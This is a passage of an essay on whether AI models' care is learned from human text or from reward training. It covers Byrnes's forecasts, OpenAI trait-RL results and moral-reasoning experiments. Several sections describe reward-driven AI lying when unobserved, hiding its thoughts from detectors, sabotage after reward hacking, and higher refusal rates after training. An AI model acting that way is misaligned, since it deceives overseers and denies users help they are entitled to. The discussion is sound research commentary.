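The last step in the argument is from reward to ruthlessness. A system that searches for whatever raises its score will turn a mild aim into an extreme one. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes "make her happiness as certain as possible", which drugs would do. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", because the score falls only when someone notices. Such an assistant, scored on whether the nursing student feels better, would have no reason of its own to mention that her resit deadline is nine days away. If she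 stopped writing after hearing about it, the reminder would even lower the assistant's score.

Byrnes thinks preference training in current assistants avoids the worst of this because it is gentle. A penalty keeps the model close to how it behaved before this training, and pushing much harder tends to produce nonsense rather than cunning. He doesn't think a system that has to learn all its behaviour from reward can be trained this gently.

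### Human kindness as a product of reward

People learn from reward too, and most of them are not sociopaths, so Byrnes needs to explain the difference. His explanation, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), is that the brain has a built-in reward function that makes pain bad, eating when hungry good, and dozens of other things good or bad. One part of it, which he calls *Approval Reward*, fires most strongly when two people are attending to each other. If the other person seems pleased, that feels good, and if she seems upset, it feels bad. The signal then spreads to times when she is absent and one only imagines what she would think. He hypothesizes that Approval Reward comes from a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain.

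An ordinary reward would not have this effect. Byrnes imagines someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He argues that the robot would come to want to be noticed following rules, rather than take pride in following them. Whoever presses the button sees only behaviour, so a convincing pretence earns as much reward as sincere behaviour. Approval Reward, by contrast, responds to thoughts. If a friend of the student sees her message at midnight and considers ignoring it, he pictures how she would feel and winces, though she would never find out. He would wince even if he pretended to care.

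In Byrnes's view, human care is itself shaped by reward. Evolution built an unusual reward that taught people over their lifetimes to care how others are doing, and those people wrote the forum posts on which language models train. Byrnes therefore doesn't think reward necessarily undermines care. He thinks the effect depends on whether the reward responds only to a system's observed behavior or also to its thoughts and desires. He guesses that the human reward could be written in dozens to hundreds of lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are. He also cannot rule out that they would work only on a creature that grows up in a human body among other people.

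If a drive for approval motivates kindness, that kindness may seem to be a means to a good feeling rather than final concern. Byrnes responds with a story about Alice, a retired hospice nurse snowed in with her dying daughter. Nobody will ever know whether she comforts her daughter, does the dishes or does something cruel, and he predicts that more than 90% of people in her place would offer comfort. His prediction is surely right, but it doesn't show that the drive for approval is the cause. As a commenter points out, parents have a particular instinct to care for their children, and many grown children leave the care of their parents to others.

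A commenter on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes's fuller account of the drive, raised a related objection. The commenter argued that Approval Reward could sustain a custom of enforcing norms but couldn't have started it, since people punish even harmless lapses like bad fashion. Byrnes welcomed the criticism and suggested that the first social patterns arose from non-social causes.

Another commenter, on *Foom & Doom 2*, questions the contrast between brains and language models. The commenter suggests that children may pick up parts of their culture just by being exposed to it, and that if kindness is one of them, people learn it somewhat as models do. Byrnes replies that in every culture it has occurred to someone to be mean, so exposure alone can't determine whether a person is kind, and that people choose each time according to what they want. The commenter concedes the general point, but both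 sides argue from plausibility and the exchange produces no test.

### Replies to the forecast

Most of the critics in the comments accept what Byrnes says about present models but dispute the conclusion he draws from it. One of them points out that humans plan well enough to build a civilisation without being ruthless. A good enough imitator might copy how humans learn and invent, along with human social instincts. Byrnes answers that models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate how the person changes in between, at least not well enough to do the same in a subject nobody has invented yet. If a model founded a new field unaided, that would be strong evidence against this answer, though it wouldn't show whether the model had stayed kind while doing it.

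A second critic thinks developers can keep teaching character for as long as the system learns, and gives better than even odds that the result will be "nice AIs". People often interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which tends to reinforce those values. A system might likewise check each new lesson against its existing character. Someone who pursues a subgoal, such as a promotion, usually notices if achieving it has defeated its purpose. Byrnes objects that the objective would eventually overwhelm all of this.

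They disagree here about proportions. If one training example in ten concerns character throughout training, that share stays the same however large the total grows. The dilution Byrnes describes requires the share to shrink towards zero, and continual learning does not force developers to let that happen. But a fixed share of the examples does not guarantee a fixed influence, since the other examples may reward conduct that the character examples discourage.

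A third reply appeals to evolution. Ancestral humans did better when others took them for good allies, and this pressure produced people who mostly are good allies, because others are hard to fool and keeping two stories straight is tiring. The critic adds that overseers of AI could do better than our ancestors, since they can inspect a network's internals and run the same situation many times. Byrnes thinks keeping two stories straight is easy, since people do it whenever they discuss a television plot and then the actors. He thinks lying tires most people emotionally, not intellectually. He also points out that evolution selected the human reward function itself, whereas AI developers normally write one and leave it in place. He thinks inspection wouldn't solve the problem, because developers who found scheming could retrain from scratch and get the same result, or train against the detector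 and teach the system to hide its thoughts.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disagrees with Byrnes about what the future system would be like. He expects that if something like Byrnes's reward-driven AI arrives, developers will probably use language models as a component, and that many of today's safety methods will carry over. If so, the new system would start with imitated care, and the question would again be how much of it remains after further training.

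Marks and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, share some of Byrnes's worry about scale, suspecting that longer and more intensive post-training could make assistants less like characters. They leave open how anyone would notice. But more post-training need not mean that text is losing influence. Byrnes himself distinguishes the computing power used for RLVR from RLVR's influence on the model. Much of that power goes into generating answers and relatively little into changing weights, so the total could rise steeply while the influence of text stayed almost intact.

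### Whether a character can grow up

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026), a post by Bostock, assumes for the sake of argument that post-training selects a character, but argues that the character will fail anyway. Human text contains no superintelligent AI whose conduct a model could copy. When RL takes the model past any human example, the model has to extrapolate what its character would want, and it may not extrapolate as people would.

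Bostock describes how a model's character affects its step-by-step reasoning. The model suggests several plans, compares them and picks one. A robot with a kind character that finds a baby between itself and the coffee machine won't suggest kicking the baby aside, and would reject that plan if it did come up. RL makes the model more effective at both suggesting and picking plans. At some point, the model will reason with concepts that no human has had, and human text doesn't show what a kind person would think of them.

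People also revise their values as they meet new ideas. Bostock's rough picture is that a person uses the same low-level signals to build a model of how the world is and another of how she would like it to be, and adjusts each to fit the other as she learns. Rewarding a model for solving endless programming and mathematics problems would not produce this kind of adjustment. Bostock doesn't claim to know exactly how either process works, only that they are different and so are unlikely to lead to the same values.

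Commenters question the break the post draws between a human-level character and a superhuman one. One expects the motives strengthened by post-training to persist, because the model never starts from scratch and asks what a superintelligence would do. On this view, a character that only performs virtue might turn on people once it became powerful, but it would have been bad all along. Another finds that near-term rewards don't seem to change long-run aims, and suspects that an extremely strong coding model could be trained with little data to pursue any of several visions of the future without harming its coding. A third notes that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no example to follow either.

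A further reply treats RL as picking out the character's own lucky attempts, which limits how far it can move the character. For any act $A$,

$$P(A \mid \text{success}) \le \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{success})}$$

Suppose the character succeeds at a task once in a thousand attempts and does something callous once in a million. Training only on the successes can raise the rate of the callous act to one in a thousand at most. After a second round on a new task that is just as hard, the upper bound rises to one, so it no longer limits anything. A long course of training on ever harder tasks could therefore make the character almost arbitrarily callous, but only if callousness kept helping it succeed.

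Bostock also sets a much stricter standard than care. He asks whether a superintelligence would end up with the values that people would reach after long reflection, and regards anything less as fatal. A system could value people's welfare for its own sake and still differ from them about much else. Byrnes predicts a system with no concern for anyone, whereas Bostock's argument would also apply to one whose concern survived in distorted form.

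### Which observations would count

Byrnes and his critics agree that current assistants are mostly kind, that imitation is the main reason, and that flawed rewards can make them worse. They disagree about whether RLVR makes models less kind even when the rewards are sound. Researchers could test this by training copies of one base model with increasing amounts of RLVR, on tasks where cheating is never rewarded, and checking each copy's concern for people in unfamiliar situations. If Byrnes is right, that concern should decline somewhat with each increase, whereas the persona theory predicts little decline as long as a decent person could have done the rewarded work.

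Tasks that do reward cheating can't separate the two views so easily, because both predict harm. The inoculation experiments separate them better, since Claude's sabotage stopped when researchers had asked for the cheating, although the cheating was the same. At that scale, the harm seems to have depended on what the rewarded act implied about the character as well as on the reward.

For the forecast, a commenter asked Byrnes what he would think if models stayed decent once RL dominated. He named three cases, each with a model that is not sociopathic:

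- Developers skip pretraining, train a model from random weights by RLVR alone, and get a decent system. He would "definitely" be confused.
- RLVR goes so far that the model's private reasoning is no longer recognisable in any language. He would "probably" be confused.
- RL produces results that the base model would essentially never have produced, however cleverly one sampled from it. He would "maybe" be confused.

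He adds that being confused is a weaker response than changing his mind. The first case is the clearest, because such a model could not have copied its decency from anyone. The third is closest to current practice, and researchers can estimate how improbable a trained model's answers are under its base model.

Byrnes is less certain about language models than the title of his 2026 post suggests. In *6 reasons* he says that they show behaviour typical of Approval Reward, and he describes the dispute over whether that behaviour will survive as the models grow more capable. His answer to who is right is "Beats me". He is much surer about systems that never imitate people, and no experiment on today's assistants can test his view of those systems.

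The critics' view would gain support if a model's kindness declined with more RL, and fastest where the model believed nobody was checking. Continued kindness in such tests would be reassuring only to the extent that the model could not tell it was being tested, and Byrnes expects more capable systems to be better at recognizing tests.

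## The view that reward can teach care

Byrnes thinks that reward made people care about one another, through an inborn drive for approval that nobody yet knows how to build into a machine. Some researchers are more hopeful about ordinary reward training, and think that rewarding good conduct in enough realistic situations can make a language model more considerate in general. This could be true even if the model first learned about consideration from human text. The argument for reward is that it acts on the model's own behavior, while imitation teaches the model how caring people write.

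### What a score can reach

Suppose the assistant gives the nursing student the wrong date for her resit, and she then mentions that she has booked a holiday for the week of the real exam. The example replies in SFT come mostly from writers who had the date right, so they contain little about how to admit this mistake. In RL, the model makes the mistake itself, and can then get a high score for admitting it and helping her move the holiday, or a low score for ignoring it.

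Reward can also distinguish kind conduct from kind words. A model can learn the phrases in a sympathetic forum post without learning to check a date before giving it. If the score depends on whether the student got the right date, the phrases alone don't raise it. Reward can also take a model beyond the average writer. For example, rewarding it for noticing the student's isolation can make it do so more often than the example writers did.

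This argument depends on what the score measures, because a reply that only sounds responsible may score as well as one that is responsible. It therefore needs experiments in which the rewarded behavior also appears in situations where it was not rewarded.

### Rewarding good traits

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment, conducted at OpenAI. The researchers drew up fifteen traits and had a language model write realistic conversations that test them in twelve fields, from medicine to creative writing. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. The traits include truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness, caution where harm would be hard to undo, and protection of the weaker party in an unequal relationship. Two of the traits come especially close to care. One,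 which the researchers call situational attunement, is recognizing the user's real state and giving help in a form she can use now. The other is solving a task in ways that preserve people's safety and dignity.

They then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. One received a standard mixture of RL tasks, and the other received the same mixture with 5% replaced by the trait conversations, scored for the traits. On new conversations of the same type, the second model scored 0.607 and the first 0.406. This test covered only seven of the fifteen traits. It left out the two closest to care but included protection of the weaker party, which rose from 0.50 to 0.72.

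The effect spread well beyond these conversations. On 53 independently built tests in areas such as deception, reward hacking and mental-health support, the trait-trained model did better on 44, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The gain was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the loss was significant on three. The average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 tests that used data from real use of OpenAI's products, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The improvement therefore seems to reach real users, but it is smaller for them than on the other tests.

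Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model whose trait conversations were all about health. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On programming tasks designed to tempt a model into cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. This is roughly the reverse of the insecure-code experiment, in which bad conduct spread from one narrow subject. Another model, trained without any health or science conversations, still improved on the health tests.

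A conversation about medication doesn't teach a model not to cheat at programming. If training a model to be honest with patients also makes it honest in code, something must already have connected the two. Human text is the obvious candidate, because the two tend to go together in people. On this reading, reward strengthened a character that the model already had. Jagadeesh and colleagues lean towards this view. They suggest that pretraining may teach personas, that a little SFT may draw one out only shallowly, and that RL on good traits may *entrench* it, making it harder to dislodge. In a post about the work, they add that they had not first trained the model on synthetic documents to elicit the behaviour, so whatever character reward strengthened came from the model's ordinary earlier training.

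The effect still depended on what was rewarded. When the researchers scored answers for the traits, the model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests. When they kept the same 5% of conversations but scored answers for general helpfulness and instruction-following, it did not improve significantly on any of them. Any existing link between patients and programming therefore showed in the model's behaviour only when the traits were rewarded.

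Another possibility is that the reward mainly taught caution. On the alignment tests, the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests, against 13.2% for the baseline, and in everyday chat refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. On the test of emotional reliance on the assistant, the trait-trained model scored perfectly but refused 40% of the time, against 7% for the baseline, and turning a lonely person away is not always caring. Refusals don't explain all of the improvement, since among questions that both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by 0.11 on average. But seven of those 20 are the trait tests, which closely resemble the training data, and without them the average gain is about 0.06.

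### Whether the traits hold

Care should also persist under pressure, and Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they placed instructions before the conversation that told the model to play a bad medical adviser. The equal-compute baseline's average score on five health and mental-health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336. Instructions to play a careful adviser helped both models by about the same amount, so the trait-trained model had not simply become unresponsive to instructions.

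In the second, they trained models further on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and measured how much their scores dropped.

| Test | Drop without earlier RL | Drop after trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

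Both models learned to give worse medical advice, as they were trained to. The model without earlier RL also began to behave worse in general, while the trait-trained model mostly did not. This is roughly what one would want from a caring character that had picked up a bad habit.

However, the comparison model in this experiment had no RL training, unlike the equal-compute baseline in the other experiments. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of any kind of RL might make conduct harder to change. If so, the result is weak evidence about the effect of rewarding good traits in particular, and a long course of badly chosen rewards might entrench bad conduct just as firmly, a risk they also warn about.

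### Rewarding cooperation

Other researchers have rewarded moral conduct in *social dilemmas*, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, credits Tennant and colleagues (2025) with showing that a reward for moral actions, added to the game's payoff, can train language models to cooperate over repeated rounds. An and Du (2025) instead rewarded moral reasoning.

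Singh asked whether such training holds up when someone tries to talk the agent out of it. Singh mainly tested a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which Google had already trained as an assistant. It played the repeated game against an opponent that copied the model's previous move. Some copies of the model received the game payoff plus a reward for moral actions. Others received the payoff plus a score from 0 to 4 that another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave their moral reasoning, based partly on whether it supported the chosen action.

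The test used short stories with four possible choices. In one, a poor family cannot pay for the medicine their sick child needs, while a wealthy customer waits. Each choice had ratings for harm, deception, selfishness and similar traits, which were averaged into a score where lower is better. To pressure the agent, Singh put instructions before the story to set morality aside or play an amoral character.

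Under pressure, the untrained model's score worsened by 0.162 on average, compared with 0.031 for the model rewarded for its reasoning. Singh sometimes calls this a 5.2-fold improvement but warns that a ratio of two small numbers is volatile. The size of the reduction and the lack of overlap between the error ranges are safer evidence. Rewarding moral actions worked about as well (0.032), but rewarding only the game payoff hardly helped (0.153).

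A second experiment, with 205 stories and five repetitions of the training, added the most useful control. A quarter of the training games now included pressure, and exposure alone might have made the agents robust, so Singh gave one group the same exposure but a random score between 0 and 4. Its choices worsened by 0.168 under pressure, about the same as the untrained model's 0.175. The choices of the group rewarded for moral reasoning worsened by only 0.030, a 5.8-fold reduction from the untrained model.

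This shows that the score must carry information, though not that the information must be about morality. A judge that rewarded careful reasoning on any subject might have had the same effect, and Singh did not run that control. The judge was also a language model whose moral views came partly from human text, so some of the care that seems to come from reward could have come from that text, through the judge's scores.

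The agent was also already cooperating in more than 95% of rounds before the moral training started, so the reward for moral actions had almost nothing to correct and applied in only 10 of 3,040 plays. Even so, the agents with this reward worsened by only 0.045 in the second experiment. A reward applied so rarely could hardly have created a good disposition. It may have strengthened an existing one, or, as Singh allows, some general feature of sparse rewards may explain the result.

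Evidence from inside the network also points to strengthening. Singh found a direction in the trained model's internal activity that separates stories with pressure from stories without it. The same direction clearly separated them in the untrained model, so that model already represented the pressure. A second direction captures how the trained model's activity under pressure differs from the untrained model's. Adding it to the untrained model's activity produced 83% of the average robustness that the full training produced. The large effect of adding one direction suggests that the untrained model already had most of what it needed to resist, though that direction came from the training.

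### Where moral rewards fell short

The training also lowered the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ETHICS, a set of questions about whether an act is wrong or an excuse reasonable, from 78% to about 67%. Singh checked that the drop came from changed answers, not garbled ones. The lower score needn't conflict with the agent's better choices in stories, since training could, for instance, have made it condemn too readily. But the drop counts against the idea that reward gave the agent a better grasp of right and wrong.

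In a much smaller version of Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, the judge gave nearly the same score to everything, and Singh reports that the model learned to say moral things rather than do them, which reward was supposed to prevent. The gap between the two kinds of reward narrowed in larger Gemma models, where the judge's scores varied more. Results from one model family can't establish the trend, but they suggest that a score changes a model's conduct only when the score depends on that conduct.

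Role-play remained the weak point. When playing a famous schemer from fiction, the agent rewarded for its reasoning scored 0.167, compared with 0.045 without pressure and 0.280 for the untrained model in the same role. An amoral role not tied to a famous character had almost no effect on it. The persona selection model offers a natural explanation. Human writing supplies the caring character, but it also includes a great deal of text about famous schemers. Post-training does not delete these schemers, though the moral rewards made them harder to bring out.

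### Socialization and how it comes undone

These experiments reward good conduct and then test it, but a deployed model goes through many kinds of training, some of which reward only finished work. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) offer a mathematical theory of such mixed training in *Alignment by Socialization*. They define *socialization* as the process by which people's rewards shape how an agent chooses between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. For example, when a bereaved customer calls a phone company, its assistant can sell him a more expensive contract or leave him alone.

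In the theory, many copies of an agent face the same situation. The environment rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that took it multiply by some factor $m$, and the rest disappear. Suppose the environment rewards the sale in 80% of rounds, and a share $f$ of the copies makes the sale. The population's long-run growth rate is

$$G(f) = \log m + 0.8 \log f + 0.2 \log(1-f)$$

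This is highest where $0.8/f = 0.2/(1-f)$, which gives $f = 0.8$. A population that always makes the sale dies out the first time the environment rewards restraint. So selection favours taking each action as often as the environment rewards it. If people never reward the sale, the best value of $f$ is zero.

This matching can sustain callousness as well as care. If callousness is rewarded in one round out of five, a fifth of the copies in the fastest-growing population stay callous. Brennan and colleagues say that socialization leads to whatever the environment rewards, good or bad. They also note that RL on a learned reward does not generally produce this matching.

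An agent can approach the best share by counting. Suppose people reward restraint $h$ times, and the agent then moves to a *sandbox*, here an automated training environment that rewards only completed sales, for $n$ further rounds. Its chance of making the sale is

$$f = \frac{\alpha + n}{\alpha + \beta + h + n}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are imaginary earlier observations in favour of the sale and of restraint. They express how the agent leaned before any experience. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $h = 100$, the agent enters the sandbox with about a 1% chance of making the sale, and it takes 100 rounds there to raise this to one half. But small chances add up, and a first violation is more likely than not by round 12. Ten times as much socialization delays the halfway point tenfold, to round 1,000, but the likely first violation only to round 37. An agent that forgets fares much worse.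 If each round moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome, the sandbox brings it to one half within 7 rounds, however long people had trained it.

Brennan and colleagues then compared two ways of learning in small neural networks. One kind learned to predict which action people would reward, and the other learned from reward to repeat its own successful actions. Memory mattered a great deal for both. In situations where people had never rewarded the task, a predicting network that kept rehearsing its whole history broke the rule only 12% of the time after about 21 sandbox rounds per situation. Without rehearsal, it broke the rule more than 97% of the time after three or four rounds. With rehearsal, the reward-trained network was more reliable in the sandbox, where it never broke the rule, but less reliable when the value of the task rose well beyond anything in training. It then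 chose the task 69% of the time, against 9% for the predicting network. These networks received only two numbers per situation, so it would be unwise to expect the same of language models.

Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment on an open language model. The model would face tasks that pair a goal with a rule, and the researchers would vary the value of the goal and the seriousness of the rule separately. Some copies would learn first from human feedback and then in a sandbox that rewards only finished tasks, and others would do the reverse. The researchers would also vary the length of each phase, whether the model learns by supervised prediction or by RL, and whether it rehearses its history. They would then measure how quickly the sandbox undoes the effects of human feedback, how much human feedback it takes to undo the effects of the sandbox, and whether a valuable enough task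 still leads the model to break the rule.

Any language model in this experiment would start with a leaning towards care learned from text. The counting formula combines this leaning and human feedback only as the sum $\beta + h$. A model with a strong leaning and little feedback could therefore have the same sum as one with a weak leaning and a lot of feedback, and no test of their behaviour in the sandbox could tell them apart.

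Running the experiment in both orders could separate them. According to the formula, undoing $h$ rounds of human feedback takes about $h + \beta - \alpha$ sandbox rounds, whereas undoing $h$ sandbox rounds takes about $h + \alpha - \beta$ rounds of human feedback. With invented numbers, if text had left a leaning towards restraint worth 50 observations and each first phase lasted 100 rounds, undoing the feedback would take about 150 sandbox rounds, and undoing the sandbox training would take only about 50 rounds of feedback. Roughly equal numbers would suggest that reward accounted for nearly all of the behaviour. A language model may not learn by anything like counting, so the exact figures would mean little, but a large difference between the two orders would still be informative. The experiment would be cleanest with a base model, because an open assistant's leaning towards restraint could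 also come from earlier reward training.

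## Whether either kind of care is genuine

Someone could accept every result about how text and reward shape an assistant and still deny that the assistant cares. On this view, an assistant that notices the nursing student's isolation has learned what a caring person would write to her, which it can do without caring about her. The worry has a long history in robotics. As *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) puts it, a person whose robot says it is sorry about her bad day can ask whether it really feels sorry.

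### The actress who plays a kind person

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) is about intelligence, but a sceptic about care can apply one of its examples. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows a man well enough to predict his mistakes. She would make the same mistakes when playing him, but that would not show that she was as prone to error as he is. Predicting a person is also a different task from being one. Anyone can make up nonsense words, but giving a 20% chance to the next word a speaker will make up requires knowing a great deal about that speaker. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if models trained on prediction, the harder task, ended up thinking the way people do.

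A sceptic can extend this to feelings. A widower writes a sad letter because he is sad. A model that predicts the letter has to work out what his sadness will make him write, but it doesn't have to be sad or wish him well.

One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objects that the post conflates two claims. The commenter accepts that the training task is a prediction task, but says it doesn't follow that the trained network is a predictor, and thinks the post argues only for the first claim. The commenter adds that by 2024 the question no longer mattered in practice, because developers were also training models on synthetic data and human feedback.

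The image also assumes that a performer with its own aims stands behind the role, which may not be true of a language model. If someone in the audience collapses, an actress playing a doctor drops the role and shouts for a real one, because she was pretending and has other aims. On the shoggoth picture, something comparable stands behind the Assistant. If nothing does, nobody is pretending, and the sceptic must instead object that the kind words have no one behind them. That objection concerns what the system lacks, so it needs an account of what care requires.

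### What a machine might lack

*Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* divides empathy into three parts. *Cognitive* empathy is recognising what someone feels. *Emotional* empathy is sharing the feeling while keeping track of whose it is. *Motivational* empathy is concern for the person's welfare and readiness to act on it. According to the article, current AI has only the cognitive part. If an assistant tells the student that it shares her disappointment, the statement is untrue however well the model words it, because the model does not feel disappointment.

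*The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* is about recognition, an attitude that one subject can take or withhold towards another. It argues that recognition requires voluntariness, a capacity for consciousness, and mutuality, and that chatbots meet none of these conditions. Its example is a chatbot called Linda, which asks someone what they are excited about when going home. Linda doesn't choose to ask, since random algorithms trained on human utterances produce its words. The article ranks those words below compliments from a man being dangled off a skyscraper.

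Care may need less than recognition does. A parent cares for a newborn who can't yet recognise anyone as a person, and a surgeon cares for a patient under anaesthetic, so care doesn't have to be mutual. Whether a model's care is voluntary is harder to assess. If a voluntary kind remark can't follow from how the speaker was made, people fail the test too, because nobody chooses the upbringing that made her kind. If the speaker only has to be someone who would have acted differently had she wanted to, the answer depends on whether anything in the model functions as wanting. The randomness in a model's replies doesn't settle this either way, because a random draw picks the reply but the network sets the probabilities.

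The deepest disagreement is about consciousness. *Why care resists coding* cites an argument by Montemayor and colleagues that empathy is an in-principle limit for medical AI. The paper warns that simulated feeling may resemble empathy but lack its moral basis, which includes sensitivity to vulnerability and accountability for one's actions. The psychologist Anat Perry has written that AI will never know how it feels to be human. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, reply that today's systems are the wrong basis for judging what artificial empathy could become. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* adds that requiring feeling is stricter than health care's usual standard, which asks a clinician to understand a patient's feelings and communicate that understanding.

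The clinical standard is too weak for care because a con artist could meet it. He understands exactly how a lonely widow feels and tells her so, but he lacks the motivation to help her. The clinical definition leaves out that motivation, and a test of feeling would not measure it directly.

### The functional reply

Philosophers call a state *functional* if its causes and effects define it. On a functional account, a system cares about the student if some state inside it tracks how she is doing and steers the system's actions toward her good. A nurse at the end of a run of night shifts may feel very little as she checks a drip, but most people would still say she is caring for the patient, because of what she watches for and what she would do if the drip ran dry. Strong feeling doesn't guarantee care either. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) points out that a person may respond emotionally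 without fully understanding the other's situation.

The functional account requires a state that follows someone's welfare through many different signs and leads to different actions as their needs change. The obvious objection is that the account counts too much as care, since a pendant alarm that phones for help when an old man falls also responds to something about him and acts for his good. But the alarm responds only to a jolt, so it would call an ambulance if he dropped it on the kitchen floor and do nothing if he were starving. Its designers may have cared about his welfare, but the alarm tracks only one sign of it. The requirement excludes the alarm, and might exclude some chatbots. It also makes care a matter of degree, which defenders of the account have to accept.

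The title finding of *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) suggests how a chatbot might fall short. People like the replies, but the replies tend to follow a template. A template doesn't by itself show a lack of care, since people's letters of condolence often follow one too. For care in the functional sense, what matters is whether the model leaves the template when the student needs something else. If she writes that her resit starts in an hour and she can't find the room, a paragraph about how stressful this must be is evidence against care, even if raters like it.

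None of this answers a critic who holds that care requires feeling by definition. That critic would have to say that the nurse is not caring for her patient at that moment, or that her feelings at other times make up for it. But if an assistant can't care because it can't feel, that is true whether it learned from forum posts or from scores.

### Performing for an audience and working for a score

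Some objections depend on where the care came from. A sceptic might say that care learned from human text is a performance for an audience, and that care shaped by reward is concern for the reward.

Pretraining has no audience, however, because nobody grades the model's predictions for kindness. But people write most public text for others to read, and some are kinder on a forum than at home. A model that learned from them might therefore learn a character whose kindness depends on being seen. Text that presents compassion mainly as something useful can also teach instrumental concern. Novels and diaries, though, show what people do and think in private, and Byrnes's point that kindness in human writing is seldom part of a scheme applies here too. Researchers can test whether the Assistant is kinder when it has an audience.

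The charge of performing fits reward training better, because judges do score the model's replies there. But this doesn't by itself show that the model is trying to please them. The commenter on Yudkowsky's post rejected a similar inference, that a model trained on a prediction task must be a predictor, and mentioned a related slogan from AI safety debates, "reward is not the optimization target".

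### Why a rewarded model need not aim at reward

The simplest kind of RL changes a model's weights $\theta$ after each sampled answer $y$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

Here $r$ is the answer's reward, $b$ is the average reward, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make that answer more likely. The reward enters only as a multiplier, which affects how far the weights move and determines whether the answer becomes more or less likely. The formula doesn't require the network to receive the score as an input or to represent it. Training strengthens whatever in the network produced a high-scoring answer, whether or not that had anything to do with scores.

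Suppose two mechanisms in the model affect its reply to the student. One follows her interests and pushes toward the attentive reply with strength 1. The other predicts what a rater would like and pushes toward the same reply with strength 0.2, because it is still weakly developed. When the model gives the attentive reply and scores above average, the update strengthens each mechanism in proportion to its push. The mechanism that follows her interests therefore gains five times as much, even though the reward came from a rater's approval.

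That result depends on both mechanisms favoring the same reply. In conversations where flattery scores higher, the approval mechanism favors flattery, while the mechanism that follows her interests still favors the attentive reply. Each rewarded flattering reply then strengthens the approval mechanism by 0.2 and weakens the other by 1. The table adds up the changes over 100 rewarded replies. The numbers are invented, and all the steps have the same size.

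| Replies in which flattery won | Follows her interests | Predicts approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | +100 | +20 |
| 10 of 100 | +80 | +20 |
| 50 of 100 | 0 | +20 |
| 60 of 100 | −20 | +20 |

So a model selected by reward may or may not come to aim at reward. The approval mechanism gains in every row because it always correctly predicts what the rater prefers. The mechanism that follows the student's interests is protected because it starts out stronger and raters seldom prefer something bad for the student. A system that starts from nothing has no such mechanism for reward to strengthen, so Byrnes's prediction about reward-driven systems could be right even though training by reward doesn't in general imply aiming at reward.

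Evolution provides a parallel. Natural selection favoured parents whose children survived to have children of their own, but a father who sits up with a feverish child is not trying to spread his genes, and many people who love children use contraception. Parental love exists because it aided reproductive success, but few would conclude that it is really concern for reproductive success.

### Two routes to the same weights

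The question of origin becomes clearer if two models are trained differently and end up identical. Suppose one developer trains a model on human text and then on example replies by kind writers, while another relies heavily on reward. By an enormous coincidence, the two models end up with exactly the same weights.

The thought experiment supposes that the two kinds of training produce the same behaviour on every message and the same network inside. No actual pair of training runs would do this, but identical behaviour on a single message is easier to imagine. In the earlier worked example, ideal imitation would give the same mix of replies as reward training at β = 1 if 28% of the example writers answered factually, 38% attentively and 34% with flattery. The student could not tell from her conversation which training the model had received.

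The two models then give the same probability to every reply in every situation. Anything researchers find inside one is also inside the other. They resist pleading equally well, and the same further training would change them in the same way. They show the three marks of care to the same degree. A test for feeling could not tell them apart either, unless whether a system feels depends on its past.

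Someone who says that only one of them cares must therefore hold that genuineness depends on history, as it does for banknotes. A forged note that matches a real one atom for atom is still a forgery, because the mint didn't print it. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* cites a version of this idea from Lim and Okuno (2015), who held that authenticity requires preserving something's original methods of production as well as its essential features. On this view, a theme-park castle with towers and parapets would be more convincing if skilled artisans had built it with techniques like those of the 18th century. Likewise, whether empathy seems authentic to people may depend on whether it developed the way human empathy does.

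But judging care by its origin doesn't clearly favour care learned from text. If Byrnes is right that an inborn reward taught people to care, a model trained by reward resembles human development more closely, at least if its reward is of the right kind. If people learn kindness mainly by growing up among kind people, the model that imitates human text has the better claim to genuine care. Anyone who uses this standard has to settle how people come to care before applying it to models.

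The defender must also accept that the difference between the two models could never matter to the student. She would have no reason to prefer one for advice, and if someone swapped them overnight, neither she nor anyone else could tell. This position isn't absurd, since people value an original painting over a perfect copy. But it makes genuineness something like provenance, which is a strange thing to worry about when the concern is whether a system will look after people.

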